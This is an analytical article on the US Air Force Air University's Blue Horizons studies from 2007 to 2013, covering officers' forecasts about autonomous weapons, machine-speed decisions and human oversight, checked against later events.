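# Blue Horizons: the US Air Force's Air University studies of future war, AI and autonomy

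## What Blue Horizons is, and its first study in 2007

Blue Horizons is a US Air Force program in which officers study what war may look like 20 to 25 years ahead. The Center for Strategy and Technology (CSAT) runs it at Air University, the service's institution for professional military education, on Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama. The chief of staff, the Air Force's senior uniformed officer, sets a question each year and receives the answer. In the early years the researchers were students at two Air University colleges, Air Command and Staff College (mostly majors) and the Air War College (mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels). Since 2015 the program has been a ten-month fellowship. Its older papers record what serving officers expected of autonomous machines long before the current generation of AI. Many of the first papers focused on 2025, which has now passed.

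### From Air Force 2025 to a yearly study

CSAT started at the Air War College in 1997, a year after Air University finished Air Force 2025, a much larger study of the future. General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff, ordered that study, and 260 officers worked on it. Their report ran to 3,300 pages in ten volumes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force 2025* (1996).

The officers began with alternate futures, which are contrasting but plausible worlds that planners use to test their plans, not to make predictions. They varied how far the United States engages abroad, how fast technology advances and spreads, and how widely power is dispersed, and wrote a history for each of four combinations. In one, transnational corporations hold most of the power. In another, an enlarged China has overtaken a United States in economic trouble. The team then looked for systems that would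 be useful in all four worlds and kept ten of 43 candidates. The ten included uninhabited combat aircraft that could stay over a target area for a day or more, and "attack microbots", machines about a millimeter across that would fly and crawl in swarms. The officers expected people to move out of the cockpit and direct operations from a distance, "in the loop". The phrase has since taken on a stricter sense, in which a person must approve each action of the machine.

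Official accounts differ on when Blue Horizons began. Air University's *Forging the Future of Airpower* credits the idea to General T. Michael Moseley, then chief of staff, in 2006. Air University's *The Air Force Blue Horizons Study* gives 2007, when the deputy chief of staff for strategic plans and programs tasked the university with a series of long-range studies. The two dates need not conflict, since the idea could have come before the order. Most of the published student papers are dated April 2007, and they followed an elective course and five months of writing, which puts the start of the work in 2006. The Air Force wanted a smaller study every year because its earlier studies of the future had been large, expensive and rare, and the last had been eleven years before.

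The questions for the first eleven years, as Air University lists them, were in substance these:

- 2007: Which strategic trends and capabilities could advance or disrupt air and space power?
- 2008: Which future concepts, and which enabling technologies (those without which a given system could not be built), should have priority?
- 2009: How should Air Force culture, organization and education change to cope with disruptive technology?
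- 2010: How can the Air Force deter nanotechnology, biological, directed-energy, nuclear, space and cyber attacks in 2030–2035?
- 2011: Does the 2007 technology assessment still hold?
- 2012: What does global strike against any target, anywhere, require in 2035?
- 2013: What threats and opportunities arise in two scenarios of world order?
- 2014: Which technologies and concepts would let sensors and weapons act at long distance, and keep acting, around 2040?
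- 2015: How can the service bring force to bear by 2040 where strong enemies contest its access?
- 2016: Which competitive strategy would prevail under those conditions?
- 2017: How can the Air Force exploit time to prevail in 2040?

None of these questions is specifically about artificial intelligence, so readers have to look for the officers' views on it in studies of cyberspace, long-range strike or world order.

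### Fifty-four officers and ten months

The 2007 study was called Horizon 21. Twenty-four students from the Air War College and thirty from Air Command and Staff College carried it out, and Air University acknowledged in its report that it was not the work of scientists or futurists. The students were mostly operators who spent ten months becoming "not expert in, but conversant with" four fields: cyber-technology, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), biotechnology, and directed energy (lasers and microwaves as weapons). Another group studied what these fields meant for space. AI was covered in papers on computing, satellites and small aircraft rather than as a separate field.

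Each student took a 45-hour elective on science and its likely progress, chose a topic and spent five months writing. The project directors assigned no topics because they thought whatever interested an operator was probably important. This motivated the students but left the coverage to chance. The students visited laboratories and companies and interviewed specialists, and a few surveyed panels of experts. They then wrote the joint findings in workshops. The directors selected 46 of the 54 papers for the report, and Air University's *2007 Research Papers* (2017) lists 21 for public reading. The three papers that this section draws on at length each open with a notice that the views are the author's and do not reflect official policy.

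Four students briefed the results to Air Force planners and scientists, one on each field, at a meeting described by Callier (2007) in *Air War College, Futures Groups Meet, Discuss Technology Impact on Defense Industry*. None of them spoke on autonomous aircraft, but the cyberspace speaker, Lieutenant Colonel Mark Mattison, had written about machine speed, using an idea from the Air Force fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd. Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, called the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle faster forces the other to react to a situation that has already changed. Mattison expected that by 2025 the defense of computer networks would run on a loop of microseconds, which only automated systems could keep up with.

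### "Remote, robotic, cheap, small and swift"

The joint findings go further than most of the papers. The officers wrote that weaponry was becoming "remote, robotic, cheap, small and swift". They expected intelligent autonomous machines to be built cheaply in large numbers, and thought war might change from large-scale killing into a long contest among machines, fought over great distances and wide areas, mostly without lethal force. They also expected weak states and small groups to get the technology, because civilian firms now developed much of it and sold it worldwide.

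The 2007 study called the extreme case "Bubba Einstein": a lone attacker with a grievance, strong convictions and technical skill, who uses available technology in a way nobody foresaw. It treated surprise at how an enemy uses a technology as a greater danger than surprise at the technology itself. It argued that an opponent could defeat an air campaign without an air force, for example by contaminating fuel with nanoparticles, using biological agents, launching cyber attacks or blinding pilots with lasers.

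Much of this has held up, though it came about in a way the officers did not list. *Defeating the Drones* (2026), from the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research institute, presents small drones as a threat to air bases because they get around traditional air defenses by coming in massive numbers, flying low and changing design quickly. Four of the five adjectives fit these drones well, while "swift" fits the pace of redesign better than the speed of flight. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a policy report, warns that massed Chinese drone attacks could overwhelm American forces and cause the United States to lose a war over Taiwan.

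The expectation that the contest would be mostly non-lethal looks wrong. In *Airpower at Any Scale*, Air Force general Slife recalls that on January 28, 2024 an Iranian-backed drone killed three American service members, ending a 70-year claim that no American had come under air attack. The attack is good evidence that weaker actors can now use air power, but it is weak support for Bubba Einstein because the attackers had a state behind them.

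### Five papers on autonomy, checked against 2025 and 2026

*Accelerating the Kill Chain via Future Unmanned Aircraft* (Cheater, 2007), by Major Julian Cheater, an F-16 pilot, opens with a scene set in 2025. An unmanned aircraft over a city matches a driver's face to that of a known terrorist. The car is seconds from a crowded market, and the aircraft's software sends the commander of the air operations center a request for permission to fire. Cheater asked which technologies would most shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Airmen call this process the kill chain and divide it into six steps: find the target, fix its position, track it, validate it and apply any restrictions, engage it, and assess the result. In 2007, the steps from finding a target to engaging it took under 45 minutes, and the goal was ten. Cheater thought they could take seconds by 2025.

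The saving would come from software on board that would identify the target, compute its exact coordinates, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to bystanders, check the rules of engagement and the list of forbidden targets, and send the commander only the information needed for a decision. Cheater's evidence was a survey of 73 specialists, of whom 46 answered. They each chose the three technologies they thought would matter most to unmanned aircraft in 2025. Artificial intelligence received 29 votes, propulsion 19, information technology 18 and computer processing 17. Cheater conceded that respondents from industry might favor their own products. A larger weakness is that the survey asked about importance, not speed, so the figure of seconds rests on Cheater's own reading of technical trends.

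Cheater was more original on the human side. In this account, the aircraft could carry out all six steps but could not decide to engage, and an officer at the air operations center for the Middle East told Cheater that this decision would probably take longer than everything else combined. Faster machines would therefore leave the commander as the bottleneck. Cheater proposed delegating authority to lower levels where possible and changing a culture that distrusted automation. The paper leaves aside the legal and moral questions, which are hard to separate from the proposal because a commander with seconds to answer, who sees only what the software has selected, has little chance of finding its mistakes.

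It is hard to say whether the chain now takes seconds because, as Cheater pointed out, the time depends on the target, the rules in force and who holds authority. Cheater's forecast that one supervisor would direct several cooperating aircraft is easier to check. In Afghanistan, a single aircraft had required four or five controllers. *Achtung—Swarm!* (Bolen, 2025), an Army major's proposal for new units, still described combat drones as working alone or in small groups on reconnaissance and precision strikes.

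The opening scene also depends on a machine that can recognize an unwilling person's face. Another student, Major Mark Skouson, asked experts about this. His paper, *How the Air Force Should Stay Engaged in Computer Vision Technology Development* (2007), used the Delphi method, in which a moderator questions experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them each other's views between rounds. Thirteen researchers, with an average of 26 years since their doctorates, proposed 35 advances in computer vision, the extraction of useful information from images. Eleven of them then estimated when each advance would mature, which Skouson defined as being widely used or performing as well as people. For recognizing the faces of people who do not cooperate, five chose between 2015 and 2022, two chose between 2023 and 2030, and four chose later or never.

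For 34 of the 35 advances, most respondents expected maturity by 2030. The exception was "visual thinking" capable of abstraction, association and creativity, which eight of the eleven put after 2030, one of them suggesting it might be impossible. The panel was most clearly wrong about this one. Image generators that turn a written request into a picture in almost any style came into public use in 2022. Whether they think is open to dispute, but they are widespread, which was enough under Skouson's definition of maturity. Three of the eleven also doubted that the detection of faces in complex scenes would mature by 2030, but it was an ordinary phone function well before 2025. The panel's forecast for self-driving in mixed traffic was better. The largest group, five panelists, expected it to mature between 2023 and 2030, and by 2025 driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in several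 American cities. No panelist changed an answer in the last round, so the figures show a spread of individual judgments and very little of the convergence that the method is meant to produce.

Skouson compared these dates with the needs listed in Air Force 2025 and concluded that civilian laboratories would deliver most of the technology on time. Skouson recommended that the Air Force pay for what those laboratories would neglect: sensor networks, the merging of data from many sensors, people who could move technology from the laboratory into service, and the harder parts of AI, perhaps through prize competitions. Skouson also warned that adapting civilian technology would cost money. For instance, civilian software of the time labeled pictures using the text around them, which reconnaissance images lack. The warning seems to have held up, since Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis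 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, was still writing in January 2026, in *Sensing the Threat*, about how to put computer vision to operational use.

Two other officers wrote about aircraft far smaller than Cheater's. According to the summaries that Air University printed, Lieutenant Colonel Russell Taylor argued that drones smaller than a bumblebee could change how the United States fights by 2025. They would carry sensors everywhere, act directly against targets, and produce so much data that the Pentagon would need automated decision systems to make sense of it. He reasoned that laboratories were already developing many of the parts. Major William Davis asked a Delphi panel about the timing. The panel expected swarms of "nano air vehicles" within ten years, or by about 2017, but only for surveillance, because such small aircraft could carry hardly any explosive.

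Both dates have passed. If drones still worked singly or in small groups in late 2025, as Bolen wrote, the swarms were at least eight years late by Davis's estimate. The drones considered a threat to air bases are much larger than insects, large enough to carry a charge that kills several people, which is the limit Davis's experts had identified. Taylor expected rivals to catch up eventually. According to The Washington Times (2025), an Air Force think tank had found by April 2025 that the Chinese military was making progress on swarms for strikes and intelligence gathering.

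Cheater kept a person in the decision, but Major Michael Manor proposed removing the person in satellite defense, where nobody on the ground can react in time. Manor (2007) wrote *Autonomous Defensive Space Control via On-Board Artificial Neural Networks* three months after China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. Satellites in low orbit spend much of their time out of sight of their ground stations. When a reading went out of bounds, the software of the day switched off the affected system and waited for engineers, which could take hours, days or weeks.

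Manor wanted a neural network on board, a program made of many simple connected units that pass a signal on when their combined input crosses a threshold. Trained on the satellite's normal readings, it would detect an abnormal pattern, classify it as jamming or a laser, shield or shut down the exposed parts, and switch them on again once the satellite had passed out of range. Manor estimated that an outage might shrink to under 15 minutes. (The explanation of the technique is loose in places. A trained network keeps adjusted connection strengths, and does not store a record of its past actions as Manor suggested.)

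Manor had little evidence to draw on. A ground-based network called Satellite as a Sensor already flagged odd readings from satellites in high orbits, but it needed an operator to label events, and nobody had tried it against a real attack. Manor ran no experiment and surveyed no experts, but used four scenarios from another officer to consider when Washington would pay for such a system. Manor acknowledged limits that included too few sensors, weak on-board computers, months of training, and the risk that a wrong move would send the satellite tumbling. The network would hardly help against a missile, because the satellite's orbit brings it back over the same spot in less than two hours. Manor recommended testing the system on retired satellites first, then developing an on-board version, and also changing a command culture that required several layers of approval for any fix.

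Neural networks have now controlled satellites, roughly when Manor's paper, which looked about 25 years ahead, expected. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, reported the first AI-based controller to steer a satellite's orientation in orbit, trained in simulation by trial and error. On July 28, 2026, AFMC, the Air Force command responsible for research and procurement, announced a similar demonstration by the service's own laboratory. Kuper's *US Air Force demonstrates AI control of satellite in orbit* states that this network also controlled orientation. Pointing a satellite is very different from deciding that someone is attacking it, and neither test tried what Manor proposed. Other autonomy in orbit uses no machine learning. Whitney (2025) noted that an experiment in which four small satellites kept formation without GPS relied on classical tracking algorithms. Secret work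 may have gone further than these public tests.

### Does agreement with Air Force 2025 validate the study?

Air University ended its 2007 report by arguing that Horizon 21 validated the earlier Air Force 2025 study, which in turn gave more reason for confidence in Horizon 21. The two studies had different methods, participants and charters but came to "remarkably similar" conclusions.

This kind of agreement is evidence about the future only to the extent that the two groups were more likely to agree if they were right than if they were wrong. If shared habits would have led them to the same conclusions either way, their agreement provides almost no evidence.

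The 1996 team imagined future worlds and then looked for systems that would be useful in them, while the 2007 students started with technologies they chose themselves. But both groups were mostly mid-career officers at the same university, writing for the same office and talking to similar laboratories and contractors. Seven students reviewed Air Force 2025 for lessons to guide the new study. Skouson took the list of military needs from it, and Cheater quoted one of its contributors. Both studies concluded that superiority will be harder to keep, that procurement is too slow and that information matters more, but these claims are broad enough that few defense studies would reject them. Both teams also called for heavy investment in military education, which is predictable because they worked at a military university.

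Three years later, the Air Force's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, working outside CSAT, also urged the service toward autonomous systems, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2010) reported. His agreement is stronger evidence, though he belonged to the same service, and RAND, the policy research organization, has judged that the Air Force's long-term plans "have not always proved particularly farsighted". The outcome by 2025 is a harder test than agreement among forecasters. The two studies also agreed on tiny machines, with Air Force 2025 describing millimeter-sized attack microbots and Horizon 21 describing swarms of machines smaller than a bumblebee, but no air force has shown either in service.

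## The 2008 study: four scenarios, 58 systems and decisions at machine speed

The 2007 students chose their own topics, so their papers could not show which technologies the Air Force should fund first. For the 2008 study, the chief of staff asked about priorities. Geis, Kinnan and colleagues (2009) answered in *Blue Horizons II* by ranking 58 imagined systems and the 172 technologies needed to build them by 2030. Colonel John Geis, the lead author, directed CSAT. In two short paragraphs near the end of their summary, he and his colleagues also argued that machines would have to take over many decisions in war while people looked on.

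### Four worlds in 2030

The team drew its four alternate futures from challenges in the US National Security Strategy. The officers who wrote the scenarios spent a year on research and traveled to the regions concerned.

In the China scenario, China's economy may have overtaken America's, but its armed forces still lag slightly behind. At the start of a war, they can still use missiles, submarines, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons to keep US forces out of the western Pacific as far as Guam. The team thought a war over Taiwan was unlikely because the two sides were becoming more alike. It thought an economic crash or a shortage of food or energy was more likely to cause a conflict.

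In the Russian scenario, the country grows rich on oil, gas and minerals while its population shrinks. Short of manpower, it builds a smaller, professional army with better equipment. It may clash with NATO over which neighboring states can join the alliance. The team thought this scenario was the most likely of the four to involve large land battles.

The Nigerian scenario starts when foreign investors withdraw and the economy collapses. Islamic parties win early elections, but the Christian-led government refuses to give up power. The country breaks apart and oil production stops. American forces then have to keep the peace and deliver relief in a country of more than 225 million people.

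In the last scenario, a jihadist group takes over an oil-rich territory in the Middle East and acquires everything a state has except recognition. It uses the oil money to fund a terrorist campaign against the Arabian monarchies, which do not want American ground troops near Islam's holy cities. The team therefore saw a greater need for combat robots, unmanned vehicles and covert special forces.

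### How the team scored systems that did not exist

For each scenario the officers read the scholarly literature and interviewed officials in the State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the governments concerned. They then held a Delphi exercise with 22 senior civilian and military strategists from the Department of Defense. The researchers worked through the scenarios with three opposing teams over several rounds, whereas Skouson had questioned participants anonymously in 2007. The 2008 format sounds closer to a wargame, and it may have let senior officers sway junior ones.

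Air Force planners, students and researchers from several agencies drew up the list of 58 systems, and scientists checked that industry could build each one within 20 years. The last step was value-focused thinking, in which analysts agree on a set of goals, give each goal a weight, score every option on every goal and add up the weighted scores. Armed forces often use methods like this to decide what equipment to buy or which bases to close, according to *Operational Research* (2023), a survey that cites the Blue Horizons work as an example. The team followed *Foundations 2025*, the 134-measure model behind Air Force 2025.

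In this invented example of the scoring, a long-endurance drone and a satellite that guards other satellites each receive marks from 0 to 10 on three goals. The goals have different weights in a war with China and in an insurgency.

| Goal | Drone's mark | Guard satellite's mark | Weight in war with China | Weight in insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find targets | 8 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Survive attack | 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
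| Protect satellites | 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the war with China, the drone scores (0.4 × 8) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.3 × 1) = 5.0, and the guard satellite scores 6.0. In the insurgency, the drone scores 6.4 and the satellite 4.6. Their order reverses because the same marks are weighted differently in each war.

The team listed the technologies each system required, then scored each technology based on the systems that depended on it.

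### What came out on top

Geis and colleagues expected a different ranking for each scenario. They got almost the same ranking in all four, and concluded that an Air Force equipped to fight China would also have what it needed against insurgents or in a failed state. Only space systems changed rank much between scenarios. In a conference talk reported by the trade magazine Defense Technology International, Geis explained that participants did not expect insurgents to attack satellites, so defenses against such attacks scored low in those scenarios. The magazine noted that the overall result contradicted the prevailing view among top Pentagon officials that counterinsurgency and deterring China required different equipment.

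Defense Media Network's *The USAF’s Blue Horizons II Wish List* gives the top ten in order:

1. An unmanned combat aircraft that flies ahead of or beside crewed aircraft and directs small drones of its own
2. A "cyberspace UAV", a program that moves through networks, defends them and can attack an enemy's
3. A laser on the ground whose beam mirrors in orbit direct at targets anywhere on Earth
4. A solar-powered laser in space
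5. An aircraft with three laser turrets
6. A long-endurance unmanned aircraft with heavy bombs or electronic weapons
7. The F-35 Joint Strike Fighter
8. A fast long-range bomber that defends itself with directed energy
9. An attack aircraft armed with lasers and microwaves
10. A hypersonic aircraft that can strike anywhere within two to three hours or put small satellites into orbit

The winner, called Pathfinder, was to be stealthy, carry powerful jamming equipment and operate autonomously. It resembles the unmanned combat aircraft that the Air Force is now building. Five of the ten were unmanned, probably counting the cyberspace UAV, which is software. The feasibility check seems to have been loose. Geis described the flying laser as a huge nuclear-powered aircraft with a range of 80,000 nautical miles, and conceded that the reactor might be politically impossible. No air force has publicly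 fielded any of the lasers in third, fourth or fifth place.

The F-35's seventh place is odd, because the team also advised that short-range fighters would be less useful in 2030 and that the system then on order would not meet the Air Force's needs. The team had hoped to find a short list of technologies that would make many systems possible, but 57 of the 58 systems needed at least one technology ranked below 100th. Defense Media Network identifies the F-35 as the exception. Dropping the bottom fifth of the technologies would also have ruled out some systems in the top quarter. The team therefore advised the Air Force to fund research across the whole range, at a time when science and technology received 2 percent of its budget.

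### How much of this comes from the method?

The order of two systems can change between scenarios only if the weights change enough, so a ranking that holds in four very different worlds may be a less safe guide for spending than it looks. If the insurgency weights in the invented example were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the guard satellite would stay ahead, by 5.65 to 5.35, and anyone who saw only the rankings might conclude that the type of war hardly matters.

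Geis and colleagues wrote that each scenario had its own weights, but their summary does not list the weights or identify the people who did the scoring. Some suppliers of data asked to remain anonymous. According to Defense Technology International, seven in ten of the people involved operated Air Force systems. People with similar experience could easily give similar weights to the same goals in all four scenarios.

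A more favorable explanation is that Pathfinder, which could jam, attack and defend itself, may have beaten the other systems on every goal, which would have kept it ahead whatever the weights. But it is much easier for a system to be good at everything on paper than in practice. As the team described them, the scores measured how useful a system would be but not its price, which favors ambitious designs. In Air Force 2025, too, reasonable changes to the weights had left the ranking of systems unchanged. The team's surprise at the result suggests that nobody steered it, but an unintended effect of the method would have surprised them just as much.

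The two studies also shared people. Geis had co-written the alternate futures for Air Force 2025, and Gregory Parnell, who helped build its scoring model, co-wrote *Blue Horizons Study Assesses Future Capabilities and Technologies* (Geis, Parnell and colleagues, 2011), the journal article on the 2008 work. Agreement with Air Force 2025 would therefore prove little, as with the 2007 study.

The ranking of the technologies changed even less across the scenarios than the ranking of the systems. This adds little information, because a technology's score comes from the systems that need it and cannot change much if their scores barely change.

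The figure of 57 out of 58 may also be less striking than it looks, because complicated machines need many technologies. Suppose each system needed eight technologies drawn at random from the 172. The chance that all eight were in the top 100 would be 100/172 × 99/171 × ... × 93/165, or about 1.2 percent. On average, 0.7 of the 58 systems would then need only top-100 technologies, compared with the one the team found.

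A technology that many systems need ranks higher because it gets value from all of them, so most of the technologies a system needs should rank higher than a random draw would put them. If each needed technology had an 80 percent chance of being in the top 100, and each system needed eight, about ten of the 58 systems would need nothing from the lower ranks, and finding only one would be remarkable. If each system needed 18, chance would again produce about one. Whether the result is remarkable therefore depends on how many technologies each system needed, which the summary does not give.

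Even if the figure is sound, it is a poor argument for funding everything. No budget would cover all 58 systems, and it is reasonable to cut a technology that only the unwanted systems need. The loss of systems from the top quarter is a better argument, but it assumes that nobody else would develop what the Air Force dropped. The team expected NASA and other agencies to supply some technologies, including space launch and batteries.

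### From the OODA loop to the OODA point

Geis and colleagues based their argument about machine decisions mainly on the claim that technology is making war faster, rather than on the scoring. As each side speeds up, they argued, Boyd's OODA loop shrinks toward an "OODA point", at which its four steps happen almost together. People cannot keep up with a cycle that short, so machines must carry it out, following a commander's intent programmed in advance. People then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they can only watch the machine and stop it if necessary.

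The claim about speed has some support in the top ten, since nine of the systems move faster than sound and five work through cyberspace or directed energy. But these were imagined systems, and a fast weapon does not always require a fast decision. A commander who sends a hypersonic aircraft on a two-hour flight may have had days to choose the target. The claim is strongest in defense, where the enemy chooses when to attack. A defender facing a missile close to an air base or an intruder in a network has only as much time to decide as the attack takes.

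There are reasons besides speed to want autonomous machines. A U.S. Air Force summary of *Technology Horizons*, the chief scientist's 2010 study, bases the case for autonomy on greater capability, manpower savings and lower costs. An air force with those aims could automate most of the work and still have a person decide whether to fire, at least when there was time.

A commander's intent is also hard to program when the aims conflict. The same team expected the targets of 2030 to be mobile and visible only briefly, often in dense cities or inside buildings that international law protects, and it wanted weapons precise enough to harm nobody else. An officer would have to weigh such a case very carefully, and the OODA point depends on someone having already done this and put the judgment into code.

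The team argued mainly by comparison with antivirus software. Every Air Force computer already had a program that carried out the commander's intent of keeping the disk free of viruses, because a virus can enter faster than a person can react. The team expected the practice to spread to unmanned vehicles and missiles that find and destroy targets, and to the defenses of air bases and the US mainland.

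This is good evidence that a large military organization will hand a decision to software when its people are too slow to make it, but much weaker evidence that it should do so with weapons. If antivirus software deletes a harmless file, a technician can usually restore it, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong car. Antivirus software also works on its owner's computer, while a weapon acts on other people.

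The best reply is that armed forces accepted automatic and irreversible action long before 2008. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without a separate order, and the Army's Patriot air defense system has an automatic mode. These systems show that irreversibility alone does not rule out machine decisions. But they protect a small area against fast objects that are seldom harmless. Even so, in March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a returning British Tornado jet and killed both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as a missile. An unmanned aircraft searching a city would encounter far more harmless objects than a Patriot battery does. The reply therefore supports the team's forecast for base defense much better than its forecast for machines that go out and look for targets.

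Some designers require human approval even in air defense. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes AI agents that combine reports from several sources and recommend a response, which a person must authorize.

The team responded to worries about control by saying that the person on the loop could stop the machine "as necessary". This seems doubtful at the speeds the team described. To stop a wrong action, an operator has to notice it, understand that it is wrong, decide to intervene and press the switch. Those steps are also an OODA loop, and the team's whole argument depends on people being too slow to complete one.

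The operator can usually stop only actions the system has not yet taken. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defense system engages one target per second and its operator needs 20 seconds to recognize a fault. The system will have fired at 20 targets by then. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty software update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. An operator under attack has another reason to hesitate, because switching off the defense leaves the base exposed.

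More time does not always help. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide and still accepted the software's classification. A veto is more likely to work with slower weapons, such as a drone that flies toward its target for ten minutes and can turn back. With the fastest systems, people have to exercise most of their control before the fighting, when a commander decides where the machine may act, against what and for how long.

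### The 2030 scenarios in 2026

The Russian scenario has come closest to events. In *Resurgent Russia in 2030*, Hailes, a retired colonel, treated neither enmity nor friendship as certain. *Rosja 2030 mocarstwowe marzenia i wygrane wojenki*, a Polish-language paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes the war in Georgia in 2008 and the intervention in Ukraine in 2014 as attempts to keep both countries out of NATO and the European Union. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought the large land war that the team had feared. The scenario had given Russia a small professional force, but Russia called up 300,000 reservists that September and accepted enormous losses.

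The Islamic State, a jihadist group, seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, sold oil and governed millions of people, though no country recognized it. It lost its last Syrian territory in 2019. The team's imagined jihadist state was close to the Arabian monarchies and had more money and better weapons than the Islamic State, but the team was right that the United States would avoid sending a large ground force. American aircraft and special forces supported local troops instead.

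China had three aircraft carriers in service by the end of 2025, the number the team expected. According to its publisher's summary, Geis's *Discord or “Harmonious Society”?* predicted that China would replace the United States as the greatest economic power. In 2025 China's economy was still less than two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, though larger after adjustment for prices. Team Forecastica, a forecasting group, judged that China would almost certainly fail to build a military capable of defeating the United States. That need not contradict the warning about Taiwan in *Countering the Swarm*, since China could win a war near its own coast without having the stronger military overall. The expectation that politics in China and Taiwan would grow more alike has not come true.

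Nigeria has not broken apart, despite a long jihadist insurgency in the northeast. Kinnan wrote in *Failed State 2030* that the scenario was not a forecast, but the Nigerian news site Neptune Prime wrote in a headline that American researchers "predict" the country's failure. The team expected Nigeria to supply about a quarter of US oil imports by 2030, but the growth of American shale oil has since cut Nigeria's share to a few percent. The scenario centered on a political crisis. The 2015 election could have led to such a crisis, when Goodluck Jonathan, a Christian president from the oil-producing south, lost to Muhammadu Buhari, a Muslim from the north, but Jonathan conceded and handed over power.

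## The 2012 and 2013 studies: command in a world run by algorithms

The 2008 team had argued that war would become too fast for people to decide each action. *Striking Globally*, Air University's briefing on the 2012 study, accepts this point about the OODA loop as one of ten changes to expect by 2035, but also asks what it would leave for a commander to do. The slides are terse, and two student papers supply much of the detail.

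### Ten shifts between 2012 and 2035

The chief of staff told the officers to build on the previous year's technology study and work out how the Air Force should prepare "to strike globally, on demand and in any domain, in 2035". The domains include cyberspace, so a target could be a missile launcher or a computer network. The officers described their work as a set of ideas, not a prediction, and they ignored cost.

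They made nine assumptions. The Air Force would buy a new bomber, precise positioning and timing would be available without GPS, and bombardment from space would not be practical. Enemies would contest American stealth, some missiles would get through any defense on either side, and more conflicts would put US territory within range. Small groups would pose the same problem as states in an easier form, and the United States would face surprises because it had no monopoly on innovation. The last assumption was that an enemy could degrade line-of-sight radio links but would rarely cut them off completely. It matters most for autonomy because, if it holds, a person can usually stay in touch with a weapon. The war in Ukraine has cast doubt on it. Jamming has cut off so many drones there that both sides guide some through optical fiber and give others software that can finish an attack without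 a radio link.

The officers summed up the changes in two columns, to which the table adds a short explanation.

| Emphasis in 2012 | Emphasis in 2035 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Finding and fixing | Locating a hidden or moving target becomes harder than hitting it |
| Platforms | Gateway architectures | Connections matter more than individual aircraft |
| Dogfighting | Datafighting | The side that uses data faster wins |
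| Platform maneuverability | Missile maneuverability | Better missiles make an agile fighter less important |
| Stealth | Hypersonic weapons and swarms | Speed and numbers help attackers get past defenses |
| Precision | Volumetric weapons | Some attacks affect all the electronics in an area |
| High explosive | Photonic and electronic weapons | Lasers and microwaves come into use beside bombs |
| Destroying | The "five Ds" | Forces degrade, disrupt, deny, delay or deceive |
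| OODA loop | OODA point | Machines make decisions at their own speed |
| One big base | Dispersed operations | Missiles make crowded forward bases too dangerous |

The officers thought that bombers would still need stealth to reach deeply buried targets, but that stealth would increasingly depend on creating confusion. Swarms would overwhelm air defenses by attacking from several directions at once. The 2007 panel had expected swarms to do a less ambitious job, surveillance.

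### Datafighting

The officers used "datafighting" to mean the contest to collect, combine and use data faster than an enemy. They expected it to decide a war, because targets in 2035 would be either hardened or constantly changing. They also thought that showing an enemy you could find its forces would deter it as much as showing that you would strike.

In their scheme, data become information, then awareness, and finally knowledge. To take an invented example, a radar return from a truck is data. It becomes information when software matches it to the signal of a phone on board, and awareness when an analyst adds that the truck left a missile depot an hour earlier. It becomes knowledge once a commander can say whose truck it is and act on that. The officers warned that this knowledge would be neither complete nor fully accurate.

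The truck's data would travel through gateways, which connect networks that use different equipment. In 1992, controllers passed information to fighters by voice, mostly for planned targets. By 2012, a data gateway and links between aircraft let crews attack targets that appeared during a mission. The officers expected the gateways of 2035 to draw on military sensors, public and private databases, everyday connected devices and hidden parts of the internet. Virtual assistants would help turn this data into a shared knowledge base, which would feed networks of weapons in the air and in cyberspace.

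The officers were careless about how many devices there would be. Some slides give 7 trillion by 2025–2035, while another gives both 31 billion and 56 billion. Industry estimates put the number at roughly 20 billion in 2025, excluding phones and computers. The lower forecasts could still come true by 2035, but 7 trillion would mean more than 800 devices per person. Air University's *Blue Horizons 2035* briefing (2013) repeated all three figures.

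Bowman (2012), in *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Processing, Exploitation, and Dissemination System*, proposed software to handle large volumes of intelligence data. Bowman, an engineer who had commanded two space launch squadrons, thought the United States could not afford sensors everywhere but did not need them, because other organizations already collected much of the data. The software would consist of connected nodes, like a brain. Some nodes would store finished data, others would process raw data, and a security node would check the clearance of every user and computer before allowing a connection. A program like a search engine would make the first links between nodes, and neural networks would refine them. People would at first have to confirm what the networks learned, but Bowman thought a second neural network might eventually do this instead. AI developers now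 commonly use one model to grade another's answers during training.

Bowman's test of understanding was the word "bunkers", which can mean buried shelters or golf course hazards. Language models now routinely resolve such ambiguities, but they learned to do so from enormous amounts of text rather than from the links between databases that Bowman had in mind.

The larger obstacles, in Bowman's view, were legal and bureaucratic. Combining foreign and domestic data would conflict with constitutional protections against unreasonable searches. Military networks also required approval for every new program, which could take nine months or more. One office calculated that it would need about 33 years to install a set of connecting programs that its developers could write in weeks. Bowman was much less thorough about error. In a note at the end of the paper, Bowman writes that brains see patterns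 where none exist, as in conspiracy theories, and that the system would have to avoid this, but does not explain how.

### One target, from detection to missile

The briefing's backup slides follow a group of enemy fighters approaching at 1.8 times the speed of sound. Six small unmanned aircraft fly ahead of an American bomber and detect the fighters' heat, doing what a pilot's eyes and radar would have done. Software merges the readings into one picture and sends it to every friendly aircraft, replacing the controller who once described the situation by voice. The bomber's crew assigns the targets. The unmanned aircraft turn away to delay contact but keep tracking, and the bomber fires two missiles at each fighter from more than 150 nautical miles. The sequence stops before anyone assesses the result. Elsewhere the officers warned that assessment would become harder, because an electronic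 attack may leave no damage a camera can see.

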